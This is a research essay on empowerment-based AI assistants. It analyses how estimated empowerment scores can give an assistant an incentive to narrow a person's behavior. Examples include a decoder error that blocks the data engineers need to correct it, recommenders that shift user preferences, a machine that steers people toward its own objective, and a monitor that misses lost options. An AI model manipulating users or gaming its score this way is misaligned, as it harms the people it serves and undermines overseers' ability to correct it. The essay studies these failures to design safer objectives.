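Predictability could still reinforce itself if a developer later retrained the assistant on text that people had written with its help. Suppose a writer uses her usual phrasing 90 percent of the time and an alternative the other 10 percent. If the assistant always suggests the usual phrasing, and she accepts it half the time when she had the alternative in mind, the alternative's share falls to 5 percent.

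The developer now uses the new text to retrain both the assistant and the language model that measures surprisal. The writer's usual tokens now have a probability of 0.95 instead of 0.9, so at η = 4 the assistant can complete a run of 54 of them instead of 26. If the next round halves the alternative's share again, the run grows to 109 tokens. The entropy of the writer's choice falls from 0.47 bits to 0.29 and then to 0.17, although no part of this process rewards narrowing and each round only copies the results of the one before.

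The example assumes that the developer replaces the original model as the judge of surprisal and that the writer accepts some suggestions that differ from what she had in mind. If the original model remained the judge, runs of usual tokens would become more common but would never qualify for more than 26 tokens. If the writer rejected all such suggestions, the alternative's share would stay at 10 percent. People in the human study accepted 8 percent of suggestions, but that rate does not show how often they accepted something they would not have written.

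Researchers could test this by giving the assistant to a random half of a group of programmers for some months and regularly asking everyone to solve new problems without it. If individual programmers in the assisted half came to write less varied code on these problems, the assistant would have changed their habits. The researchers could then train one assistant on each half's text, measure surprisal with the same model for both, and compare the lengths of the completions. Several rounds of this would show whether the effect grows or levels off.

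Research on other AI tools suggests that assisted text can differ a good deal from the text it would replace in training. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programs written with a language model's help were about 75 lines long, compared with 46 without it. However, *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) found no consistent trend toward more similar code after developers adopted AI tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) found that submitted programs had become more alike in syntax but still solved the problems in diverse ways. If Empower had the same effect, retraining would mostly narrow names and phrasing, which matter least to what a program does.

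There is more reason to worry about narrowing in prose. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) compares writers who have no AI, one general assistant or two specialized ones, and cites earlier findings that assistance can make different people's writing more similar in content. But people can become more similar without any one person's repertoire narrowing. Suppose ten programmers each always use one favorite variable name, all different, and later each uses all ten names equally often. The group has become more alike, but each programmer has gone from 0 bits of choice to 3.32. A language model trained on their pooled code that can't tell who is typing gives each name a probability of one tenth both before and after. Its score is 3.32 bits in both cases, so the surprisal of pooled text would not show whether each person's repertoire had widened or narrowed.

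## When a higher score becomes an incentive to change the person

Unlike Empower, ESR learns while it acts alongside a person. If her score goes up when she does fewer things, an assistant like ESR might learn to get her to do fewer things. Whether it does depends on what makes the score rise and how the training works.

### Three ways a score can rise

When a person narrows her behavior and her estimated empowerment goes up, there are three possible explanations.

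| What rose | Example | What refitting does |
|---|---|---|
| Effective empowerment itself | She stops using a switch that works only half the time | Nothing, because the rise is correct |
| Only the estimate, and the error persists | She stops pressing buttons whose lamps the decoder hasn't learned | Nothing, as long as she avoids those buttons |
| Only the estimate, and refitting removes the error | She settles on one button while the policy model still expects all eight | Brings the estimate back down |

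In the case of the unlearned buttons, the rise in the score is both a measurement artifact and a real incentive. It is an artifact because her influence has fallen. But training uses the estimate, not the exact value, so half a bit gained by keeping her away from unfamiliar buttons counts as much as half a bit gained by repairing a switch. The assistant still has this incentive after an engineer discovers the error.

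*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive is present if some behavior would raise a system's measured performance. Training reveals the incentive if the system would learn that behavior given enough capacity and experience; otherwise the incentive stays hidden. The system pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. By these definitions, a persistent error in the decoder is enough for an incentive to be present, but not for an assistant to pursue it.

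A temporary scoring error can also do lasting damage. If the assistant trains for many steps between refits of the policy model, it may encourage a habit that the out-of-date model scores too highly. The next refit would correct the score, but the person might keep the habit.

### The conditions for an incentive

For an error in the estimate to become a lasting incentive to narrow someone's behavior, four things have to be true:

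- The assistant can affect what she does.
- The score uses her behavior after that effect.
- Training credits the assistant for the change in the score.
- The error survives refitting.

If effective empowerment itself rises, there is no error to correct, so the other three conditions are enough. The table applies those three to common ways of training an assistant.

| Condition | Simulated person with a fixed policy | Person who adapts during training | Data recorded without the assistant |
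|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant affects what she does | Only by changing her situation | Yes | No |
| The score uses the changed behavior | Yes | If she changes before scoring ends | No |
| Training credits the assistant | Yes, with reinforcement learning | If training looks far enough ahead | No |

ESR's simulated people had fixed policies, but an assistant can still, to some extent, narrow the range of actions such a person takes. Suppose a simulated person presses only the four learned buttons when she is in the study and all eight when she is in the kitchen. An assistant that keeps her in the study raises the estimate from 1.5 to 2 bits without changing how she acts in either room.

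A person who adapts can form a habit, but the training may give the assistant almost no credit for it. Suppose the habit takes 100 steps to form and then adds 0.5 bits to the score at every step. With a discount factor of 0.9, ESR's standard setting, that future gain is worth about 0.0001 bits at the start, so even a tiny immediate loss would outweigh it. With a discount factor of 0.999, the gain is worth about 450 bits.

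Fixed data is not always as safe as it was for Empower. A developer could use reinforcement learning to train an assistant on old records of people working with an earlier assistant. If those records show people narrowing their behavior after certain suggestions, training could reinforce those suggestions and so give the new assistant an incentive to narrow people's behavior.

Whether an error survives refitting depends on what data would correct it. Data from a person's new, narrower behavior can correct an out-of-date policy model, but not a half-trained decoder, which has to be trained on examples of the actions she has given up.

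### How the eight-button error can confirm itself

With a decoder trained on only four of the eight lamps, an assistant scores 2 bits by steering the person to the buttons for those four and 1.5 bits by leaving her alone. If she presses all eight buttons and an engineer retrains the decoder on those presses, steering still scores 2 bits but leaving her alone scores 3, so the assistant no longer gains by steering her.

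If the steering comes first, the other four lamps never light. The engineer can refit the decoder every night, but the new data contain only familiar presses, so its predictions about the other lamps never improve. Leaving her alone would still appear to be worth 1.5 bits, so the assistant would keep steering her, which would prevent the engineer from collecting the data needed to correct the error.

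This requires the steering to be nearly complete, because even a few examples improve the decoder's predictions considerably. Suppose the decoder starts with one imaginary press of every button for each unfamiliar lamp, then adds the real presses it observes. After n real examples of a lamp, it gives the right button a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 8).

| Examples of each unfamiliar lamp | Score for leaving her alone | Score for steering her to four buttons |
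|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | 1.92 bits | 2 bits |
| 2 | 2.13 bits | 2 bits |
| 10 | 2.64 bits | 2 bits |
| 100 | 2.95 bits | 2 bits |

Two examples of each lamp are enough to make leaving her alone the better choice. Collecting them takes about 16 presses if she uses the buttons evenly, but about 800 if only 1 percent of her presses are on the unfamiliar buttons. A neural network might need many more examples than this simple decoder, but the number of presses would depend in a similar way on how often she uses the unfamiliar buttons.

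An assistant that learns by trial and error will sometimes leave her alone, but those trials may not supply the missing examples, because her habits carry over from one trial to the next. After weeks of steering, she may press the four familiar buttons out of habit even without steering. The score is then 2 bits either way, so the assistant has no reason to keep steering. It also has no reason to help her use all eight buttons again, because that would lower the score to 1.5 bits until the decoder learned the other lamps.

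The closest experimental evidence comes from the skill-learning agents that barely left the first of four rooms, though they narrowed only their own behavior. Strouse and colleagues explain that the bound becomes more accurate only by training the discriminator, which learns only from what the agent does.

### Training methods that reveal a hidden incentive

Krueger and colleagues studied a similar problem in systems that predict what people will click. Such a system can become more accurate by learning about its users or by changing them to make them easier to predict. The researchers asked which training methods would lead a system to change its own future data without its designers intending it.

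They built two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly exploit the incentive if training revealed it. In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the best prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other stops varying in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but makes the next one easier.

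The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 points per round, and one that always cooperates earns 0. The learners trained with a discount factor of 0, which counts only the current round, so they should have defected. Frequent cooperation would show that training had led them to act on the incentive to improve later rounds.

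Ordinary training almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added population-based training without changing the rewards or the measure of error. This method runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, and frequent replacement made failure more likely.

One explanation is that selection can respond to results over a longer period than each learner's own training does. To test this, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer layer of reinforcement learning that maximized total reward across rounds. The outer layer also produced cooperation, but only when the total covered more than one round.

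Population-based training produced cooperation even when learners were evaluated on a single round. The researchers suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is already benefiting at selection. A similar correlation made Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action from experience, fail in 10 of 30 runs. The failures occurred only from a special starting point, without which Q-learning always learned to defect.

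These results suggest that a short planning horizon would not be enough to protect people from an empowerment assistant. Suppose a company gives twenty versions of an assistant to different groups of customers for a year, then keeps the version whose customers have the highest estimated empowerment in the final week. Even if each version trained only on immediate rewards, the company's choice would favor a version whose customers had already settled into habits that the decoder recognizes.

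As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from whatever the first one changed. Swapping brought failures in both tests close to the level of ordinary training, although in the prisoner's dilemma small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time.

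They also simulated a news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. In the simulation, users always become more interested in a topic after seeing it, and those who like their recommendations use the service more. Selecting recommenders for accuracy made them accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. Compared with recommenders of the same accuracy that weren't selected this way, the selected ones changed users more when accuracy was above 60 percent and less when it was below.

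Context swapping did not reduce the changes in this simulation. Since the researchers built the drift in interests into the model, the result shows that selection can strengthen such a drift, but not how strongly real readers respond to recommendations.

### Removing the incentive without removing the effect

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) reruns the recommender simulation with a different remedy. The method scores recommendations as if they had no effect on users' preferences. One version uses users' original preferences to calculate the score, and another uses the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

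All the versions reduced preference drift with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw. Accurate recommenders caused more because they showed the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues also found that context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate.

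An empowerment assistant could have the same kind of side effect. If it correctly predicts that a person will press the red button and moves that button closer to her hand, she may come to press it more often, even if the assistant gains nothing from this. Removing the incentive would keep training from strengthening this effect, but would not prevent the effect itself.

Freezing the users' preferences in the score removes an incentive to change the users, but freezing the decoder on the eight-button panel still leaves one, because the score depends on the person's current presses. It rises when she shifts toward the lamps the decoder can identify. To remove the incentive in the same way, a designer would have to score the assistant on the presses the person would have made without the assistant's influence. If she would have used all eight buttons evenly, the score from the frozen decoder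 is then 1.5 bits however much the assistant steers her.

Such a score would also not reward the assistant for teaching her to use a new button. The designer would also have to work out what she would have done without the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues explain that experiments alone generally cannot identify this kind of effect over more than one step, so the designer needs a simulation or further assumptions.

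In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that training over long periods gives recommenders a direct incentive to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. They propose predicting these changes before deployment and keeping them within limits the designers consider safe, for example close to the changes that would have happened naturally. In their simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulation and still kept users engaged. An earlier version, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), adds that even recommenders trained only on immediate results can cause undesirable changes.

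### Experiments with people who adapt

These recommender results all come from simulated users. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) tested whether a machine could learn to shift real people's behavior to serve the machine's objective. In each of three experiments, 20 people used a mouse or touchscreen to make a bar on a screen as short as possible. The bar's height depended on their input and on the machine's hidden action. The machine had a separate cost to minimize.

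In the third experiment, the machine used a simple rule to set its action based on the person's input. In each pair of trials, it tried two slightly different rules, compared its own costs and adjusted the rule to lower them. By the end, people's inputs had moved toward the point that was best for the machine, which was worse for them, and the machine's cost was not significantly different from its minimum. People were still responding sensibly to the bar they saw, but the machine had changed the consequences of their choices.

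This is strong evidence for two of the conditions, at least in a laboratory. A machine can affect what people do, and trial-and-error learning can reinforce that influence even if the machine has no model of what people want. But Chasnov and colleagues studied where people's inputs settled, not whether they used fewer actions, and the machine's cost function did not involve empowerment.

### An interface trained on mutual information

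Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, trained an interface with real people on a score much closer to effective empowerment. The interface turns someone's commands, such as mouse movements or hand gestures, into actions without knowing what she is trying to do. If x is her command, s is the present state and s′ is the next state, the score is

I(x; s, s′) = I(s; x) + I(x; s′ | s) = H(x) − H(x | s, s′).

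The term I(x; s′ | s) is her effective empowerment over one step, with her commands as the actions. The other term, I(s; x), rewards commands that the situation makes predictable. Reddy and colleagues added it because they expected people to give more erratic commands when an interface confused them. They recognized that an interface could also make commands perfectly predictable by frustrating someone until she gave the same one every time. The score prevents this by including H(x), the overall variety of her commands, so a person who always gives the same command scores zero.

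However, the score does not protect variety within a situation. Suppose a woman spends equal time in four rooms, each with a four-button panel. If she uses the buttons evenly in every room, she scores 2 bits. She also scores 2 bits if she presses only red in the kitchen, only green in the hall, only blue in the study and only yellow in the bedroom, although her effective empowerment in each room is then zero. Because the exact score is the same for both patterns, it gives an interface no incentive to favor either one, and a small error in the estimator could determine which one the interface favors.

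The main study had 12 participants, who used a mouse to move a cursor to randomly placed targets. The interface rotated their movements by some angle, and they had to work out how to compensate. Each person tried five random angles. In a separate phase, they tried up to 30 angles while an optimizer searched for the one with the highest score. They used each angle for ten episodes, and the order of the phases varied between participants.

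After less than 30 minutes of training, the interface usually settled near no rotation or near a half turn, which people find fairly easy to reverse. Participants did better than with random angles, and the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with their performance. They were also much more likely to say that the system improved over time. Their average rating for feeling in control was 4.92 out of 7, against 4.08 with random angles, but the difference was not statistically significant.

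The study therefore met three of the four conditions with real people. The interface affected how they moved the mouse, the score used movements they made after partly adapting, and the optimizer favored angles that scored well.

It was less prone to self-confirming errors because Reddy and colleagues fitted the estimator to new data for each angle. A similar procedure would remove the incentive on the eight-button panel. If an engineer fits a new decoder to 16 presses for each way of using the panel, starting from even guesses about every lamp, the person scores 1.26 bits for using all eight buttons and 0.74 bits for using four. Both estimates are far too low, but using all eight buttons correctly scores higher than using four.

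It is unclear how much of the interface's success came from the exact score. A rotation is reversible, so away from the edges of the screen, the direction of a command can be inferred from the cursor's movement equally well at any angle. Differences in score between angles must come from changes in people's commands, from the edges or from the estimator, which the researchers trained for only 1,000 steps. A simple relation between commands and movements may have scored higher partly because the estimator could learn it more easily. If so, an imperfect estimate helped people in this case, because the angles that were easy for the estimator to learn were also easy for people to use.

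Reddy and colleagues did not report a separate measure of how varied people's commands were. At first, participants tended to follow curved paths that wandered away from the target, but after 150 episodes they moved toward it in straight lines. Their commands in a given situation probably became more regular, which helps anyone trying to reach a target. Their overall behavior stayed varied because the targets were placed at random, so nobody could succeed by always moving in the same direction. The study could not show how such an interface would affect people free to choose a few favorite targets.

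A smaller experiment came closer to showing that a person had lost an option. The paper's first author played Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, by moving his fingers in front of a webcam. After 200 episodes he usually avoided crashing and sometimes landed successfully. But the final interface could not fire the left thruster without also firing the main engine. He found a way to land without this option, but a player with a different goal might have missed it.

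Reddy and colleagues also scored more than 540,000 time steps of recordings from earlier studies in which people typed, controlled simulated robots and played games. The score predicted performance in four of five domains, with an average rank correlation of 0.43. In one set of Lunar Lander recordings, the assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands. For these recordings, the correlation was strongly negative when the score used the next state and positive when it used a state up to 1,000 steps later. The researchers adopted the longer delay after seeing this result, so the positive correlation is weaker evidence than if they had chosen the delay in advance.

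*LIMIT* (Christie and Losey, 2023) trains interfaces that send information to a person instead of taking commands from her. In one task, the interface knows where a lost phone is and uses lights to guide her to it. The score is the mutual information between her actions and the hidden information, given her present state. It is highest when she might go in any direction but always goes the same way for a given phone location.

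This score gives no reward for making her do the same thing every time, because her actions would then reveal nothing about where the phone is. It does reward predictable responses to each signal. In an online study with 37 people, participants found the phone more accurately with this interface than with the alternatives. Another 11 people tested interfaces that used sound, light and touch, and did better with them than with an existing method. Christie and Losey could use this score because their interface had the information that the person's actions should depend on, which an empowerment assistant usually lacks.

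## Measures and tests that tell lost options from steadier choices

Suppose a woman has pressed only the red button on her four-button panel for months. She may want red light every evening and be ready to press blue if that changes. She may press red out of habit, even on evenings when she would rather have blue. Or someone may have taken the other three buttons away. Her effective empowerment is zero in all three cases, because she does the same thing and gets the same result. To tell the cases apart, an assistant needs information about things she has not done. Researchers have tried to supply this information with random actions, learned skills and models of how a person would pursue each possible goal.

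### Random actions in place of hers

In *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020), the assistant simulates several short futures from the present situation, using random actions, and takes the variance of the final states as its score. In small gridworlds, Du and colleagues could also count the distinct final states over 1,000 simulated futures and take the logarithm, which is closer to capacity than the variance is.

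Neither calculation uses the person's policy, so neither score changes when she narrows her behavior in an unchanged environment. On the panel, random presses light all four lamps whatever her habits are, so the count gives 2 bits. If someone removes three buttons, the count drops to 0 bits.

The variance is less reliable than the count. Suppose a cart can stop at any of eleven positions on a track, numbered 0 to 10, and random actions make them equally likely. The variance is 10. If the assistant blocks the nine middle positions, the variance rises to 25, although capacity falls from 3.46 bits to 1. The variance can therefore reward an assistant for removing options. It also includes variation that nobody controls, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes equal noise everywhere.

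In a gridworld test, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person in the center, and the assistant had to move them without knowing where she wanted to go. She reached her goal in all 100 trials whether the assistant used the count or the variance. An assistant that inferred her goal also always succeeded when it chose between two candidates and one was right. It succeeded in only 55 percent of trials when the right goal was missing from its list, and in 50 percent when every cell was a candidate. Sometimes it pushed a block onto her goal, and she then stood beside the block, which gave it no further evidence. Successful trips took longer when the assistant ignored goals, at 4.8 steps with the count and 6.7 with the variance, compared with 2.6 when it inferred the goal from two candidates that included the right one.

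The researchers then tested the variance score with 20 people playing Lunar Lander. A copilot that could not see the landing site could change the player's commands. Its reward combined successful landings with a small bonus for the variance of the lander's simulated final positions. Each person played 50 episodes with this copilot and 50 with one trained without the bonus, in an order that varied between people. They landed successfully 33 percent of the time with the copilot trained with the bonus and 17 percent with the other (p < 0.0001). They also rated their control higher with the first copilot, 4.7 against 3.6 out of 7, but this difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions.

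### The cost of counting what she would never do

Before the user study, Du and colleagues trained copilots with simulated pilots, some of which had very narrow repertoires. The table gives each pilot's percentage of successful landings with its best copilot.

| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without the bonus | Copilot with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never does anything | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
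| Steers left and right but never fires the main engine | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |
| Repeats the last action 85% of the time | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |

The bonus assigns the same influence to a pilot who never touches the controls as to an expert in the same position. It still helped here, probably because a stable lander is easier for anyone to land, including the copilot.

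In other settings, a capacity measure can score influence that nobody would use above influence that matters. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a case where a person wants to enter one of four rooms within three steps. The assistant can either let her into the rooms or switch on a board with seven toggles that affect nothing else. With the board on, she can flip one toggle or wait at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories and a capacity of 9 bits. With the rooms open, she can enter any room at any step or stay outside, which gives 13 histories and about 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximized capacity would switch on the board, and she would never get into a room.

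Maximizing options can also prevent a person from using them. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a lander can't move anywhere else once it has touched down. An exploration method discussed below avoids this by rewarding the highest capacity reached at any point on a path, past or future, so the agent loses no reward by leaving a high-capacity state.

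### Estimating capacity with learned skills

Random actions rarely produce purposeful behavior, so they can miss much of what someone could do. Recent methods replace them with learned skills that lead to distinguishable states. These skills give a lower bound on capacity, and better skills bring the bound closer to the true value.

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues train one policy to carry out skills from many starting points and another to move to places where the skills are easiest to tell apart. In Craftax-Classic, a survival and crafting game, their agent unlocked seven or eight of 22 achievements per run after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent without outside rewards. In an arena with a ball, a four-legged robot learned to walk to the ball, stay near it, and use different skills to kick it in different directions.

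These results depended on which outcomes the designers counted. In the game, they counted only the agent's inventory, because counting hunger would have given the agent a reason to learn to make itself hungry. When they counted all 42 numbers describing the robot and the ball, one version got high scores by learning skills that differed only in tiny movements, without producing useful behavior.

The agent also had to try out its skills, and a person won't realistically spend months trying fifty ways of using a kitchen so that an assistant can measure her capacity. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) estimates capacity from existing recordings instead. The method uses single recorded steps, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. To predict where a skill leads, it combines the next state with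 its own prediction of where the skill leads from there. It can therefore join steps that never occurred together. If a person once walked from the hall to the kitchen, and on another day from the kitchen to the garden, the method can count her as able to get from the hall to the garden.

The estimates looked sensible, since they were highest beside the ball and at maze junctions and fell sharply at the entrances to teleporters with random exits. Garg and colleagues could judge them only by appearance because the true capacity was too hard to compute. Four older estimators adapted to the same recordings did worse. A contrastive one, similar in design to ESR's, captured only coarse trends, and a skill-based one gave its maximum value almost everywhere. When the researchers used the new estimates as a bonus for agents learning to reach goals, the agents improved in five of nine combinations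 of task and recordings and did about the same in the others.

### When the recordings themselves are narrow

One of their experiments resembles the problem of a person with narrow habits. In one set of recordings, the robot nearly always dribbled the ball when it was near it. The method penalizes skills for departing from recorded actions, because its predictions are unreliable for actions unlike any in the data. When the penalty was strong, every skill dribbled, and estimated capacity dropped at the ball, where the robot had the most control. With a penalty ten times weaker, the estimate again peaked at the ball. Recordings with more varied behavior near the ball gave good estimates over a much wider range of penalties.

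Narrow behavior lowered the estimate here, whereas it raised the estimate on the eight-button panel. An assistant trained on this estimate would gain nothing by making someone's behavior more uniform. But it would mistake a habit for a lost option, and might steer the person away from places where they have a routine.

Weakening the penalty works when unrecorded actions resemble recorded ones. A robot that has walked north and east past a ball can probably also walk northeast. But pressing one button on a panel doesn't show whether another works. If nobody has ever pressed the blue button, the record is the same whether it works or not, so no estimator can tell from the record alone. An estimator can credit the blue button only by making an assumption, such as that all the buttons are wired alike, or by using data from someone pressing it.

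A record of behavior can miss options that a person still has but rarely uses. A button pressed 1 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a record of 100 presses. An older record may show that the button worked last year, but it can't show whether someone has since disconnected it. A designer who wants to measure both capacity and effective empowerment should use old data only for capacity, because effective empowerment depends on current behavior.

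Even a correct value for capacity would not show whether a person has the options she needs. *The Geometry of Empowerment*, also by Ji and colleagues, proves that capacity guarantees some ability to adapt to new tasks when there are finitely many states and the possible rewards are evenly spread. When the rewards are unevenly spread, a state with high capacity may allow no adaptation, and in continuous environments the benefit can be arbitrarily small.

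### Counting attainable goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, count attainable goals instead of distinguishable outcomes. Their assistant takes a large set of goals a person might have, without trying to learn what she wants, and estimates how likely she would be to reach each goal if she pursued it.

A goal is a set of states in which it counts as met. Call the person's capability for goal g in the present state C(g). It is 1 if the goal is already met. Otherwise it is the average capability in the next state, multiplied by a discount factor, so it works out as the probability of reaching the goal with a reduction for delay. Her power is

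power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over all the goals. If she can choose among k goals and be certain of reaching any of them, her power is log₂ k bits.

The exponent ζ must be above 1 to satisfy an axiom about reliability. Heitzig and Potham hold that a person choosing between two certain outcomes has more power than one choosing between two coin tosses, and more generally that moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power. They favor ζ = 2. The table does not account for delay.

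| Goals the person could pursue | Power with exponent 1 | Sum with exponent 2 | Power with exponent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four, each with probability 0.7 | 1.49 bits | 1.96 | 0.97 bits |
| Two, each certain | 1 bit | 2 | 1 bit |
| Four, each with probability 0.9 | 1.85 bits | 3.24 | 1.70 bits |

If an assistant helps someone act more reliably, so that she reaches each of four goals 90 percent of the time instead of 70, her power rises by 0.73 bits and she loses nothing. If it instead makes two of the goals certain by putting the other two out of reach, her power still rises, but by only 0.03 bits. The measure rewards steadiness much more than the loss of goals here, but it can still reward the loss.

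A higher exponent makes the assistant more willing to sacrifice goals for reliability. With an exponent of 2, giving up two of four equally attainable goals to make the other two certain raises her power if she would otherwise reach each one less than about 71 percent of the time. With an exponent of 3, the threshold is 79 percent, and as the exponent approaches 1, it falls toward 50 percent.

Heitzig and Potham give an example in which the assistant deliberately offers fewer options. A person chooses from a menu of k items and is more likely to pick the one she wants than any other, but sometimes picks wrongly. Her chance of getting what she wants is e^β / (e^β + k − 1), where β measures how accurately she chooses. Her power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). For β = 2 and an exponent ζ of 2, this is about six items, which gives her a 60 percent chance of getting what she wants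 and a power of 1.09 bits. With twenty items, her chance falls to 28 percent and her power to 0.65 bits, although the capacity of the menu rises from 2.58 bits to 4.32.

This may be good menu design, but if a tired person chooses less accurately, the same formula rewards the assistant for shortening her menu, and the removed items may include the one she wanted. The formula also rewards teaching her to choose more accurately, since that would raise her power and make a longer menu worth offering (about nineteen items at β = 3).

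### The model of what she would do

Goal-based power can distinguish between the possible reasons the woman presses only red. Suppose each of the four colors is a possible goal, leaving aside delay and any goal already met.

| Why she presses only red | Effective empowerment | Capacity | Goal-based power |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants red, and would press another button if she wanted its color | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
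| She would press red whatever color she wanted | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The other buttons are gone | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Capacity and goal-based power together distinguish all three cases. Goal-based power also detects when a person presses the four buttons at random, regardless of which color she wants. Her effective empowerment is 2 bits, the maximum for this panel, but she gets the color she wants only a quarter of the time, so her goal-based power is −2 bits.

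These figures require a correct model of what she would do for each goal. A record in which she only ever presses red fits both of the first two rows and can't separate habit from purpose. If the designer assumes that people pursue their goals sensibly, the assistant will report 2 bits even for a woman who can no longer break her habit. The score then gives the assistant no reason to create the habit, but also no reason to help her break it.

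Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models and lists of goals, leading to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behavior. An assistant that could influence its own model would gain by believing that the person it helps can do everything. They also point out that using a model to make decisions changes the behavior it predicts. Because any formula will miss some aspects of power, they suggest maximizing power only softly as a partial safeguard, so that the assistant favors actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest. To discourage dependence, the designer could make the assistant assume that it might at any time start acting randomly or even against the person. It would then have a reason to keep her able to manage without it.

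The measure also depends on the list of goals, because every goal on it counts equally, including those she will never have. A list full of trivial goals would bring back the toggle board problem. A list drawn from her own recent behavior would shrink as she narrowed what she did, and the assistant would then have no reason to protect the options she had stopped using. Heitzig and Potham prefer to base the list on general statistics about what people want, which avoids this. Their evidence so far consists of proofs and small theoretical examples, and they leave tests with people to later work.

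### What a person's path reveals about her goal

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect Heitzig and Potham's measure to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between a person's goal and the path she follows, or how much someone watching her would learn about what she was after. They prove that

floor from goal-based power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information carried by her actions ≤ capacity.

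The floor holds because an observer can guess which goal she is pursuing from the one she reaches. If she usually reaches the goal she is pursuing, the guess is usually right, so her path must carry at least a certain amount of information about her goal. The proof assumes that all goals are equally likely and that no path reaches more than one.

The gap between capacity and goal revelation consists of capacity the woman does not use and variation in her actions that is unrelated to her goal. Suppose she wants warm light and cool light equally often, and presses red or yellow at random for warm and blue or green at random for cool. Her actions then carry 2 bits, 1 of which is about her goal. If she settles on red for warm and blue for cool, her actions carry only 1 bit, but all of it is about her goal. Goal revelation therefore stays the same when she becomes steadier in this way. But because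 it does not depend on variety for its own sake, it would also stay the same if someone then removed the yellow and green buttons, even though capacity would fall from 2 bits to 1.

None of the inequalities holds in reverse. On the toggle board, capacity is 9 bits and goal revelation is zero. Goal revelation can also be high when a person never gets what she wants. Suppose she has two goals, and an interface delivers the right one 90 percent of the time and otherwise fails in the same way for both. Her path reveals 0.9 bits about her goal, and the floor is 0.53 bits. If someone swaps the wiring so that pursuing either goal delivers the other, her path still reveals 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer her goal from it, but she never reaches that goal and the floor is zero.

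An assistant trained to increase goal revelation would be rewarded for making a person's goal easy to infer. Suppose she goes to the kitchen for both snacks and drinks, and the path records only which room she is in. Her path reveals nothing about which she wants. If the assistant moves the drinks to the garage, her path reveals 1 bit, but she gains nothing and has to walk farther for drinks. Goal-based power is 1 bit in both cases, ignoring the delay. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not propose goal revelation as an objective or claim that any of the three measures is safe to maximize.

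The measures often disagree even without such traps. The paper's 50,000 simulated random situations came from 1,000 environments, with 50 in each. Within an environment, capacity and goal revelation picked the same best situation 58 percent of the time, and goal revelation and the floor did so 42 percent of the time. The simulation's setup made agreement more likely, because every outcome was a possible goal and nothing was miswired. According to the paper, the language model Claude carried out the derivations and wrote the code, and the human authors take responsibility for them. The small examples here are easy to check by hand.

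### A monitor and its blind spot

For monitoring deployed systems, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second lower bound that allows goals to overlap and needs only two statistics: P, how often a person reaches the goal she is pursuing, and K, the average number of the N possible goals that her path meets. The bound is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a success rate of P and a chance rate of K/N. On a working four-button panel, P is 1 and K/N is 1/4, so the bound is 2 bits.

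They intend this as "a monitor rather than a training signal", because rewarding a system on its own measurement corrupts the measurement. The success rate must also be tracked, because the floor would still be 0.42 bits if the panel never gave her the color she wanted but always gave one of the others.

This floor also assumes that she pursues each goal equally often, which isn't true of ordinary logs. Suppose she wants red 97 percent of the time and each other color 1 percent, and the other three buttons stop working. She still succeeds 97 percent of the time, so the formula gives 1.80 bits, hardly less than before. If the calculation weights the four colors equally, her success rate is 25 percent and the floor falls to 0.26 bits. The monitor therefore misses most of the damage unless someone reweights the log. Reweighting works only if the log contains enough attempts at the rare goals,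 so someone has to ask her to try any goals she has stopped pursuing.

### A test for the incentive to narrow

Researchers could use simulations to test for an incentive to narrow, because there they can compute effective empowerment and capacity exactly. They would need at least three environments, since effective empowerment responds differently in each. In the eight-button panel, narrowing lowers it. In the choice among two reliable actions and an unreliable one, dropping the unreliable action raises it. In the two rooms, settling down raises it.

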